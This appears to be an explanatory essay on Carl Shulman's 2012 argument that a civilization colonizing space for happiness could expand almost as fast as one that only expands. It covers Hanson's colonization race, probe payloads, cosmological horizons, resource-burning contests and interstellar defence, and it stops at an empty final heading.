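# Carl Shulman's argument that spreading happiness to the stars is little harder than just spreading

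## What problem was Shulman trying to solve?

*Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* is a blog post by Carl Shulman, dated 17 September 2012, about competition for the resources of the universe. Shulman has been a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and writes about existential risk, artificial intelligence and the very long-term future. In the post, he considers whether a civilization that cares about happiness could keep pace with one that cares only about expanding.

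Shulman imagines two advanced civilizations, near neighbours in an otherwise uninhabited universe, that start colonizing outward at about the same time. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) like to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. They produce much less welfare, or even negative welfare (more suffering than happiness).

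Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They could spread at close to the maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn resources into happy lives.

This conflicts with an argument the economist Robin Hanson made in 1998 that a long race for space favours colonists who care only about staying ahead. How worrying that argument is depends on how colonists would travel and how much there is to win.

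### Probes and the reachable universe

Shulman assumes that the fastest colonists would be von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. A probe would fly to an oasis (a place with usable resources, such as a star system), set up industry there and launch more probes towards further oases.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled expansion between galaxies. A home galaxy sends probes to every galaxy within a fixed distance. The probes coast until they approach their targets, then find solar systems with suitable resources, reproduce, and send the next generation to every galaxy within the same distance of the new base. In one case, jumps are limited to 60 million light years, and the first launch reaches 148 of the 44,215 galaxies in the set. Later generations have to reach the rest,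 so the founders supply the resources for only a tiny part of the expansion.

That is why some researchers think the whole enterprise could take few resources. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilization already spread across the stars could launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe relatively easily. According to an online summary of their arguments, starting the project would take six hours of the Sun's energy output, and a small payload that builds what it needs on the spot would work far better than a resource-intensive colonization fleet.

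Given unlimited time, replicating probes could fill a territory of any size. The real territory has an edge, because the universe is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Galaxies that gravity does not hold together drift apart, and the space between them grows while a probe is under way. Cosmologists express the growth with a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today. The farthest galaxy that a light signal leaving now could ever reach lies today at a distance of

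r = ∫ c dt / a(t),

where c is the speed of light and the integral runs from now into the infinite future. The integral has a finite value because a(t) eventually grows exponentially. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a doubling time of about 12 billion years. Once expansion settles into that pattern, a traveller covers, in each stretch of 12 billion years, half as much of the map of galaxies as in the stretch before. The total then behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never passes 2.

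*Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) uses recent values for the cosmological constants and obtains a limit of 16.59 billion light years. Ord's slightly older inputs give 16.5 billion. He calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones that astronomers can in principle observe now. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the limit.

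These figures are for light, and probes would reach less. A probe that averages a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth as much matter. Speed therefore matters even for a civilization with no rivals. Delay matters much less, because Ord calculates that each year of waiting shrinks the affectable universe by about one part in five billion, or roughly three galaxies, and that it would take 50 million years to lose 1%.

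All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, and cosmologists have recently found reasons to doubt it. *Beyond j=1* (July 2026) describes survey data that favour a model in which dark energy changes over the standard model, at roughly 3 to 4 sigma. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a second large survey do not quite fit the standard theory either. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse. But Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that the acceleration had survived a recent challenge.

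Ord describes dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if the density stays constant. For any steady value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. Above −1/3, that limit disappears. For the accessible universe to be infinite, dark energy would therefore have to fade enough to end the acceleration permanently, and evidence that it is changing does not by itself show that it will.

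### Astronomical waste

Nearly everything inside the limit is, as far as anyone knows, unused. In *Astronomical Waste*, the essay that gave this loss its name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". He tried to estimate the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that with advanced technology each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds at a time, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second.

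Readers who doubt that a simulated brain would be a person can use his more cautious figure of ten billion biological humans around each star. That would make 10²³ people, and the loss would still exceed ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should care more about ensuring that humanity eventually colonizes space than about hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could plausibly cause or prevent is a matter of years or decades, so never colonizing at all would be a far larger loss. He argued that cutting the risk of such a failure by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

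In Bostrom's essay, the waste is the value lost through delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* explains that later writers extended the phrase to cover expansion that fails or goes wrong, and it quotes Shulman as an example. The wider sense is the one that matters for his thought experiment, because the Locusts do not delay. They might reach every accessible galaxy as early as physics permits, and from the Eudaimonian point of view almost all of what they reached would still be wasted.

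### Hanson's race

Hanson, of George Mason University, arrived at something like the Locusts while thinking about aliens. He thought astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence had relied too much on intuition about how advanced societies behave. Some, for example, expected any long-lived civilization to outgrow its urge to expand. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) based his prediction on a selection effect instead, so that it would not depend on guessing what the first colonists wanted. If colonists differ in their aims and a wave of colonization lasts long enough, the colonists at its front will be those whose behaviour keeps them there.

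In his model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered oases. A seed, his word for a colonizing craft, lands at an oasis and a colony grows there. After a while the colony spends what it has accumulated on new seeds. It chooses how fast they fly and how "hard" they are, which means how well they survive collisions with dust grains and cosmic rays. Better seeds cost more, so the colony can afford fewer of them. Let R stand for the resources available for seeds once the colony has paid for its launch facility, C for the cost of one seed, and A for the number it must launch for one to survive the flight. While free oases are plentiful, each colony founds on average

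G = R / (C × A)

new ones. What counts in the race is average speed: the distance from one colony to the next, divided by the whole time between landings. That time includes the stay at the oasis. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but it also slows its line down.

Hanson also assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases. Since physics limits how fast anyone can travel, he could not see how an owner would keep others away from a distant star, especially if their seeds moved at a large fraction of the speed of light. His model gives each oasis to the first seed that lands there and leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend.

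If colonies at the front have G above 1, their numbers are growing. Some of their descendants could then leave a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead without dying out. They would become the new front, and this can keep happening until the leaders move at the highest average speed they can sustain with G equal to 1. At that point, on average one of the seeds leaving an oasis survives to colonize another. The colonists burn the commons in the sense that the resources a colony put into its other seeds went into craft that were lost on the way.

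Colonies with other aims fare badly here. If a frontier colony keeps back a tenth of its resources for the comfort of its inhabitants, it launches a tenth fewer seeds, and G falls from exactly 1 to 0.9. If its descendants do the same and hold their place at the front, then after a hundred generations about one colony is left for every 38,000 at the start. They can keep up their numbers by staying longer at each oasis or by building slower seeds that take fewer resources, but then they fall behind and find the best oases taken. The result would be the same if they spent the tenth on art, worship or science.

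In Hanson's model, the regions behind the frontier fare little better. He supposed that stragglers keep the preferences of their frontier ancestors, so they try to catch up with the wave instead of settling and building lasting civilizations. He compared the outcome to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He did not present his assumptions as the only reasonable ones, and later work has raised doubts about how much of the available resources such a race would consume. Still, if the assumptions hold and selection has time to work, the good intentions of the people who launched the first probes make very little difference.

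Bostrom had a related worry about evolution in general. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organization but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. Under certain conditions, he argued, the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to control human evolution. In Hanson's race, such a policy would have to be in place before the first seeds left, because nothing sent later at the same speed could overtake them.

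### What was at stake

Shulman reasoned that if the Locusts were bound to capture almost everything, little could be done to avert astronomical waste. Preventing human extinction would still keep a civilization alive on Earth, but the galaxies beyond would go to whichever descendants or neighbours were most single-minded about expansion. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's numbers would have to regard most of the future's potential value as already lost.

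Near-equal competitiveness greatly changes how much value the future could hold. If a universe wholly in Eudaimonian hands counts as 1 and a Locust universe as roughly 0, an even split comes to about one half, provided neither side burns resources to get ahead. On Bostrom's cautious figure, half of the Virgo Supercluster alone would have room for 5 × 10²² people at a time. Shulman wrote only that such a split "could be half as good" as a monopoly. The hedge is needed because the estimate assumes that value rises in proportion to resources and that the Locusts' share counts for nothing. If the Locusts fill their half with suffering, the total is lower and might even be negative.

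Shulman compares two competitors who start close together at about the same time. He argues that instructions to produce welfare later would barely slow a probe, and that in a finite universe the race ends before such a small handicap can matter. Neither point implies that expansion is easy. If interstellar probes turn out to require ruinous amounts of resources, the Locusts will face the same problem, and the gap between the two civilizations can stay just as small. In a companion post on humanity's own prospects of reaching the stars, Shulman wrote that nobody knows exactly how hard it will be to engineer the probes or build AI.

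Because he stipulates the Eudaimonians' values, he also leaves open how a civilization would come to want happy lives, how its members would agree on what such lives contain, and how they would give that aim to machines that must act on it billions of years later.

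## Why would seeking happiness barely slow expansion?

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep pace with the Locusts by putting off the happy lives. At each new oasis, they build and launch probes as fast as they can, and they start producing welfare only when the frontier has moved too far ahead for anything done at that oasis to help expansion.

### Expanding first

The plan rests on the assumption that waiting sacrifices little value. This is true for someone who thinks a happy life five billion years from now counts as much as one today, and who expects most of a star system's matter and energy to remain after the probes have left. Anyone who heavily discounts distant welfare would think that waiting sacrifices a great deal.

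A commenter, Siddharth, asked whether the Eudaimonians would send fewer probes than the Locusts, since they would use newly mined resources for happiness while the Locusts used theirs for more probes. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would switch to producing happiness only as doing so slowed colonization less. Their frontier colonies would put all their resources into expansion, so their numbers would not dwindle as in Hanson's 1998 model.

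Hanson replied under the post. He agreed that whoever controls a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of the unburned resources at the end, but only if they are patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else first and to use oases only once these are too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience. Engineers must then be able to give a machine a goal that it will still be pursuing billions of years later.

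Hanson's remark about the initial frontier matters because delay only lets the Eudaimonians keep whatever share of the frontier they already have. If Locusts launch 99 of the first 100 probes, Eudaimonians can expect about 1% of the territory. Another commenter doubted that anyone would launch probes to create happiness, since the builders would gain nothing from it. Someone replied that a launch requires mobilizing huge resources, and that bare replicators are not an exciting cause. Probes with a payload could give their backers defence, information or other things they value.

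### Staying behind

Hanson also pointed Shulman to part of his own 2008 chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. The chapter describes colonists a million years from now, who all have much the same mature technology and are spread too widely for anyone to coordinate them. Hanson gave his package of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

As in Hanson's 1998 model, a race that took everything would leave little behind the front. But Hanson argued that a line of colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of resources at oases already far behind the front. If launching seeds sometimes leaves a little equipment over, the colonists who remain can give up on the race and settle. If a few stay at every occupied oasis, all of those oases soon become well developed. If colonists stay at only a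 few oases, those colonies grow and then send out seeds to repopulate their neighbourhood, which takes only a bit longer.

Competition at the front selects against leaving settlers behind, but only weakly. Hanson also assumed that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes far more resources than it yields, so the first settlers can hold it indefinitely. The makeup of a region's population long after the wave has passed then depends on how much of the front each type of colonist held and the fraction of its oases where it left settlers. If Eudaimonians and Locusts each held half the front, and Eudaimonians left settlers at 2% of their oases and Locusts at 1%, the Eudaimonians would end up with two thirds of the region, or all of it if the Locusts left no settlers.

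This supports Shulman, with two complications. Hanson noted that the earlier a colonist settles down, the more of the deserted oases nearby it can take. Eudaimonians who wait until the universe is full may therefore find that less patient settlers have already taken the nearby oases, so they might do better to stop well before the race ends. Hanson also called these settling strategies somewhat arbitrary, because the race does not select for any particular one. Settlers who want happy lives therefore gain no advantage from it over settlers who want something else.

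The argument also depends on colonists being able to defend what they settle. One commenter on Shulman's post feared that if colonists could not defend oases efficiently, they would have to put all their resources into attack or defence to survive. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. He conceded that having to defend a system could interfere with very long-term plans, such as extracting its energy over trillions of years so that computers could do more with it at lower temperatures. But he said the owners could at least use up the resources quickly on computation. If the happy minds run on computers, they could live out their lives before an attacker arrived, though there would be fewer of them.

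### What a probe has to carry

To produce welfare later, each Eudaimonian probe must carry instructions that a Locust probe doesn't need. Shulman pointed out that any such probe needs an AI, astronomical observations for navigation and a great deal of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all. The welfare instructions might add one part in a billion to this, or a gigabyte per exabyte. The engines, factories and shielding could outweigh the memory by orders of magnitude, so he guessed that the instructions would slow travel by perhaps a trillionth.

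Armstrong and Sandberg give figures for checking this guess. DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and a diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros would store 5 × 10²². They assume that the replicator, the part of the probe that arrives and copies itself, weighs 30 grams, and they treat 500 tons as an upper bound. Stored in DNA, a gigabyte would weigh about 9 × 10⁻¹² grams, which is about a third of a trillionth of the weight of even the 30-gram replicator.

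Extra mass requires extra fuel because the probe has to brake when it arrives. In their fusion design, a 30-gram replicator arriving at 80% of the speed of light requires a launch mass of 13,600 kilograms, or about 450 kilograms for every gram delivered. Launch mass grows in proportion to the replicator's mass, so making the replicator a trillionth heavier makes the whole probe a trillionth heavier. The delay would be smaller still if the extra mass only lengthened construction, since building takes far less time than flying between galaxies.

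Carrying passengers as stored minds could add substantial weight. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would take 100 terabytes to store, so a billion minds would weigh 16 grams even in diamond memory, more than half as much as the whole replicator. Shulman's estimate therefore assumes that the Eudaimonians send instructions for making happy people and create the people on arrival.

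Siddharth wondered whether "maximize welfare" has a compact description. Shulman replied that choosing a payload is a separate problem, but that a civilization able to build fast probes should be able to encode the one it wants. He added that a shorter directive could just require probes to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier.

That would let the Eudaimonians launch before deciding what a good life is, but they could not put off the decision forever. If the frontier averages 99% of the speed of light, it ends up 1% short of the farthest point that a signal sent at the first launch could reach. Later signals cannot reach as far, so orders for the outermost galaxies would have to leave home within about 170 million years of that launch.

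Reports coming back are harder to arrange, because the outward journey has already used up much of the time in which a signal could still get home. If the frontier averages a fraction v of the speed of light, the share of the final volume that can ever signal home is

1 / (1 + v)³.

According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), half of the civilization's territory can send a message back to the home galaxy if the frontier averages 26% of the speed of light. At 99%, only about 13% can. Anyone in the home galaxy could send orders to the rest but would never find out how they were carried out.

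### A race with an end

Even a speed penalty of a trillionth would be too much if the race went on forever. Shulman imagined the Eudaimonians and the Locusts starting 10 light years apart. After 10 billion light years of travel, that penalty would put the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind, which is trivial beside the starting gap. After a trillion trillion light years, they would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would long since have gone around them and taken virtually everything beyond.

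On the side facing away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians have a head start equal to the starting gap, D. If the Locusts are faster by a fraction p, they catch up after a distance of about D/p. The Eudaimonians end up with a sphere of that diameter, and the Locusts get everything outside it. For a gap of 10 light years and a speed difference of one trillionth, the sphere is 10 trillion light years across. The affectable universe is only about 33 billion light years across, so the boundary between the two territories is almost flat within it. The Eudaimonians would get about 49.94% of the volume, instead of the 50% they would get at equal speed.

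The size of the penalty matters more than Shulman's relaxed tone suggests. If it were a billionth, the sphere would be 10 billion light years across, and probes travelling close to the speed of light would leave the Eudaimonians only about 3% of the reachable volume. But this calculation ignores luck and gives every oasis to whoever arrives first, however small the lead. Over 16 billion light years, a penalty of a billionth delays a probe by only about 16 years. Shulman compared such differences with the random variation in the distances between stars, and with meteorite impacts and radiation from supernovae. If accidents shift arrival times by thousands of years, a 16-year delay will rarely determine who arrives first.

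Better probe technology would let a civilization reach many more galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes launched at 99% could reach about 4.1 billion. Shulman's comparison assumes that both civilizations can build equally good probes and differ only in their payloads.

The edge of the accessible universe also limits how long selection can work. Hanson's evolutionary analysis requires, among other conditions, enough generations of colonization. Armstrong and Sandberg replied to his earlier model that short hops are unnecessary, because a civilization can aim probes directly at distant galaxies. In the extreme case, all descendants are at most two colonizing steps from the founders, so colonists have little opportunity to evolve into Locusts.

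### Copying the instructions

The instructions must stay correct until they are needed. A Eudaimonian probe that lost its directive in copying would be a Locust, and so would its descendants. The commenter who asked about defence also worried that mutants within the colonization front might do better than the rest. Shulman had argued in the post that substantive mutation would be many orders of magnitude less likely than in living things, because computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits that let a machine detect and repair damage.

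How much redundancy would that take? A reader of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and lock in*, a report on whether advanced AI could keep a society's values fixed for very long periods, asked for an estimate. The answer in the comments started from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. The computer stores each bit several times and once a day resets all the copies to the majority value. With five copies, it loses a bit only if three of them flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

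10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³².

A single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would still pick up about a million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of staying intact. Keeping all five copies at each of five separate sites, in case of accidents, raises the total to 25 times the original. That would be a serious burden if a civilization did it for all its data, but a few crucial files would need little storage, since a gigabyte of instructions would become 25 gigabytes.

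The estimate assumes that someone keeps replacing worn-out hardware. A probe coasting between galaxies would have to repair itself or carry memory that barely degrades. Error correction cannot recover data if the storage material decays everywhere at once.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no cautious civilization would build self-replicating probes, since a mutated line might multiply like a cancer. Wiley (2011) replied in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that filling a galaxy takes only about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He also repeated physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that engineers could build in checks so deep that a mutated probe would never start working.

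*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) rejects the comparison with cells, because a probe probably has many cell-like components and complex software, but agrees that fear of mutation would not stop every civilization. Wiley's count is also less reassuring on Shulman's scale. With one replication for each of at least 10²¹ stars, the affectable universe would need as many replications as there are cell divisions in 100,000 human lives. Many of those people would get cancer, so engineers would have to prevent harmful mutations much better than biology does.

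Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that probes could limit copying errors with several layers of error detection and correction and a cap on the number of generations. The cap would do little to limit expansion if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

Perfect software would not prevent every kind of copying error. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, pointed out that machines cut, weld and weigh with limited precision, so a slightly faulty factory may build a worse one without a single bit changing. In his toy model, the quality of a probe after n generations is

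S(n) = qⁿ,

where q is the fraction of function that survives each copying. If each generation loses 5%, quality falls below a tenth of the original after 45 generations, and at that point he assumes that replication stops. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years.

Kowald granted that designers could in principle avoid this breakdown, but he thought they would not bother, because beings who live for a few thousand years at most would care little about distant stars. Eudaimonians who want to reach the farthest galaxies would have good reason to prevent it. Ellery thinks precise measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality. Manufacturing errors would also slow Locusts just as much. Only errors in the welfare directive would put Eudaimonians at a disadvantage, and a mutant that lost the directive would gain only about a trillionth in speed,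 so selection would favor it very weakly.

### When burning stops paying

The Eudaimonians would use resources lavishly at first. Shulman described colonists behind the front dismantling whole solar systems to build many-stage rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice that briefly made them a trillionth faster. Locusts would do such things whenever they could, and Eudaimonians would too, as long as the expected gain in territory was larger than the resources they used.

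A rocket with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of success is worth a solar system only if success would bring in more than 10 trillion others that would otherwise have gone to the Locusts or drifted out of reach. Early on, that is conceivable, because 10 trillion is only a hundred-millionth of 10²¹ stars. As the accessible universe fills up, fewer oases are left to win, and the same rocket becomes a waste. Shulman concluded that the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases they colonized, and could cut back on wasteful gains in speed well before that. This conclusion depends on the Eudaimonians being able to tell roughly how much of the race is left, and to stop safely even if the Locusts do not.

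## Could Locusts still win by burning or seizing more?

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition. He began with races that leave everyone worse off, such as Hanson's, in which colonists burn resources to get ahead of one another even though they would all prefer a slower race. The colonists could agree to hold back, and Carlsmith was optimistic that such agreements would prevent much of the waste.

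Agreements do not work with Locusts. A civilization that wants to turn galaxies into paper clips has the same reason as the Eudaimonians to sign a treaty against waste, because a burnt galaxy yields no paper clips. Carlsmith's Locusts value the burning itself, so a treaty would only take away what they want. He imagined them burning each new galaxy as fast as they could, to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. The Eudaimonians would have to do the same or fall behind. If attackers have the advantage in space, the Eudaimonians would also have to keep up with the Locusts' arsenal, which the Locusts would refuse to limit.

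These Locusts are more extreme than Shulman's, who have no reason to burn a galaxy unless they gain from it. Either kind can beat the Eudaimonians only if burning resources gives them an advantage and the Eudaimonians are unwilling to burn as much to match it. Carlsmith said that this depends on the physics of space colonization, on which he is not an expert.

### What extra speed costs

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks burning more resources gains almost nothing. In an online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, he said that a civilization could send vast numbers of probes at nearly the maximum speed with a very small fraction of its resources. He added that he had not looked into this seriously and might be wrong.

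The energy it takes to bring a probe of mass m to speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

As a probe's speed approaches the speed of light, the energy it needs grows without limit while the time saved shrinks. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about 91 million years over 10 billion light years, ignoring cosmic expansion. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy and saves only another 9 million years. A civilization without rivals would have little reason to go that fast. The AI researcher Beren Millidge calculates in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) that probes at 90% of the speed of light can reach 72% of the theoretical maximum volume, and probes at 99% can reach 97%.

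In a race, however, a lead of 91 million years would win every distant galaxy, so the Eudaimonians would have to match the Locusts' speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out what that would take. He assumed that mature colonists can convert matter entirely into energy. If they make a fraction f of their mass into probes and burn the rest to launch them, the probes reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²).

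Burning half the mass accelerates the rest to 87% of the speed of light, and burning nine tenths accelerates it to 99.5%. On Sandberg's figures, a single solar system could send more than five million kilograms of probes towards each of 10²² stars at about 96% of the speed of light.

Dust limits the speed further. As a rough ceiling, Sandberg took the speed at which hitting a grain would release enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe:

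γ = 1 + km / (m_dust × c²).

Here k is the energy that holds a kilogram of the probe together, about 66 million joules for diamond. A 30-gram diamond probe that might hit a grain of 10⁻¹¹ kilograms would have to stay below 95% of the speed of light (a γ of 3.2). A heavier probe can survive a faster collision, so Locusts could keep going faster by using bigger and better-shielded probes, until heat, radiation damage or drag from the cosmic microwave background limited their speed.

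Even an extremely fast launch would use up very little of the universe. For an extreme γ of 10⁸, Sandberg found that colonists would have to harvest a region 464 times as wide as the one they need for a γ of 2, and a single solar system can supply the slower launch. The faster launch would therefore take at most about 100 million solar systems, or roughly a hundred-trillionth of the 10²² stars within reach. Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' speed and still have almost everything left to turn into happy lives.

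A side that started out poorer would be in more trouble. Sandberg concluded that when two groups set off from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins every target. It sends the same probes to the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make them slightly faster. This advantage disappears once both sides reach a speed that neither can exceed.

A poorer group can also catch up by gathering resources first. In Sandberg's example, one group flies 200 light years at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 55% and would take 361 years to fly there directly. If the rival first settles nearby stars and pools their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group loses only because it failed to claim those nearby stars itself.

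### Sending more ships

Wei Dai accepted that adding another nine to 99.9% soon stops being worthwhile. But he thought colonists could still gain by sending more ships, with warships to escort them, and he offered a toy model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A spends an amount c_A of its resources on the contest, Player B spends c_B, and each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. Player A ends up with

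U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

Each extra unit that A spends reduces what it keeps by one unit and increases its winnings at a rate of c_B / (c_A + c_B)². A should stop when that rate has fallen to 1. Since both players are in the same position, they choose the same effort c, and the condition becomes

1 / (4c) = 1, so c = 0.25.

Each player burns half of its holdings, and they split the second galaxy evenly, as they could have agreed to do without burning anything. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1.

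The share of resources destroyed depends heavily on the size of the prize. Suppose the players compete for ten galaxies instead of one. The formula now gives an effort of 2.5 galaxies each, five times what either player owns, so both burn everything they hold. They then divide the remaining ten of the original eleven galaxies, so the contest destroys only 1/11 of the total. A single contest of this kind destroys at most a third of the total, when the prize is two galaxies.

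Many small contests in a row are worse. If colonists always compete for one more galaxy, using only the one they won last, they burn half of every galaxy along the way. They would burn even more if they considered that each win helps them in the next contest.

Replacing one of the players in the model with a Locust shows when Carlsmith's worry is justified. The Locust doesn't care about keeping anything, so it burns its entire half galaxy. A Eudaimonian competing with it for one more galaxy does best by burning about 0.21 galaxies, and wins 29% of the prize. If the prize is two galaxies or more, the Eudaimonian should also burn everything, and wins half. In this model, Locusts gain from their willingness to burn only when there is little left to win compared with what the two sides already hold. This happens late in the race, when Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to cut back.

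The model leaves out the time needed to turn a galaxy into ships. Someone in the exchange pointed out that most matter lies between the starting point and the farthest reaches of the universe. By the time colonists have stopped there and harvested much energy, the frontier may be too far ahead for them to affect it. Wei Dai answered that they might harvest stars quickly with small black holes, which convert matter into radiation. Colonists in the middle would also have new targets within range if direct flights are practical only up to, say, ten times the typical distance between neighbouring galaxies.

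Sandberg's analysis allows for this kind of waste. Once both sides fly at the maximum speed, sending extra probes can still improve a side's chances, since any one of them might arrive while a rival's probe fails on the way. Colonists could use up any amount of resources this way. Sandberg also warned that resources may be far more useful in the distant future, so using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

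A commenter in the exchange, apparently Toby Ord, estimated a 30% or so chance that an uncoordinated race would squander most of a galaxy's resources. He had once thought Hanson was probably right, but noted that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction is lost. The papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, if colonists use only the starlight emitted during the race. A star like the Sun radiates less than a ten-millionth of its mass-energy in a million years, so a race fuelled by starlight would leave nearly everything untouched. To burn most of a galaxy, colonists would need a way to consume whole stars quickly.

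Like Armstrong and Sandberg, the commenter doubted that selection would produce Locusts if colonists can reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, but conceded that this reply is weaker for travel between galaxies.

Direct flights might also lose to a fleet that collects fuel and copies itself on the way. Such a fleet could spread out during the journey and arrive at all of a galaxy's stars at about the same time. An ordinary probe that had landed 20,000 years earlier would have reached stars at most 20,000 light years away, in a galaxy that might be 100,000 light years across. Selection would also have much longer to work, because the fleet would reproduce throughout the journey. But the fleet would have to accelerate all the matter it collected to its own speed, which might slow it too much to compete.

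The comment concluded that extreme waste is plausible and worth investigating, and that there are no strong arguments either way yet.

### Taking and destroying

Locusts might also take systems that others have settled. Someone replying to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, reasoning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of those resources, because attackers must send weapons across enormous distances. On that estimate, leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This figure covers only what Locusts would burn or seize. In Shulman's example, they would also settle half the universe without a fight, and that half would produce little or no welfare.

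Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has set out the case for defence, drawing on an essay by Millidge. In this scenario, two civilizations each control a galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. The attacker could combine the power of its stars into a laser powerful enough to destroy the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But its information about targets would be 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose positions are predictable, but not habitats that change course at random.

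The attacker could instead fire projectiles that steer themselves. At 90% of the speed of light, these would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and a small push from a laser could make them miss. An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival. According to Millidge's essay, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), the fleet would have to carry all its braking fuel from home, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

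This is good evidence about wars between mature galaxies, but weaker evidence about the boundary between Eudaimonians and Locusts, where colonies may be newly founded and only a few light years apart. Wiblin accepts that an attacker could badly damage a young civilization whose industry is still clustered around fixed points. But a neighboring Locust colony would also be young, and any ships it sent to attack could not claim empty systems.

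Another objection to the 80% estimate is that the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge an attack. Wiblin recommends that defenders take their stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats. He says this would be somewhat less energy-efficient than surrounding each star with solar collectors. Eudaimonians who followed his advice would keep their territory but get less welfare out of it.

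Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize claimed resources, because the owners could destroy them before an invader arrived. That threat should deter Shulman's Locusts, who need fuel for the next step. It would not deter an attacker who wanted the resources destroyed, an exception Wiblin also makes.

Physics might also allow destruction without an invasion. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough event could tip a small region into a lower one. This change, which physicists call vacuum decay, would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate thought there was roughly a 40% chance that a civilization could cause it. The 80% estimate leaves out vacuum decay because nobody would gain resources from it.

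Someone else replied that colonists in a hurry might still benefit from starting a collapse inside their own territory. The rest of the territory would then last only a short time, so patient rivals would have less reason to fight for it. This tactic would work well against Eudaimonians, who are patient by design. Wei Dai raised the related problem that a ruthless side can threaten mutual destruction when bargaining, while a more altruistic side cannot.

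### A guard on every probe

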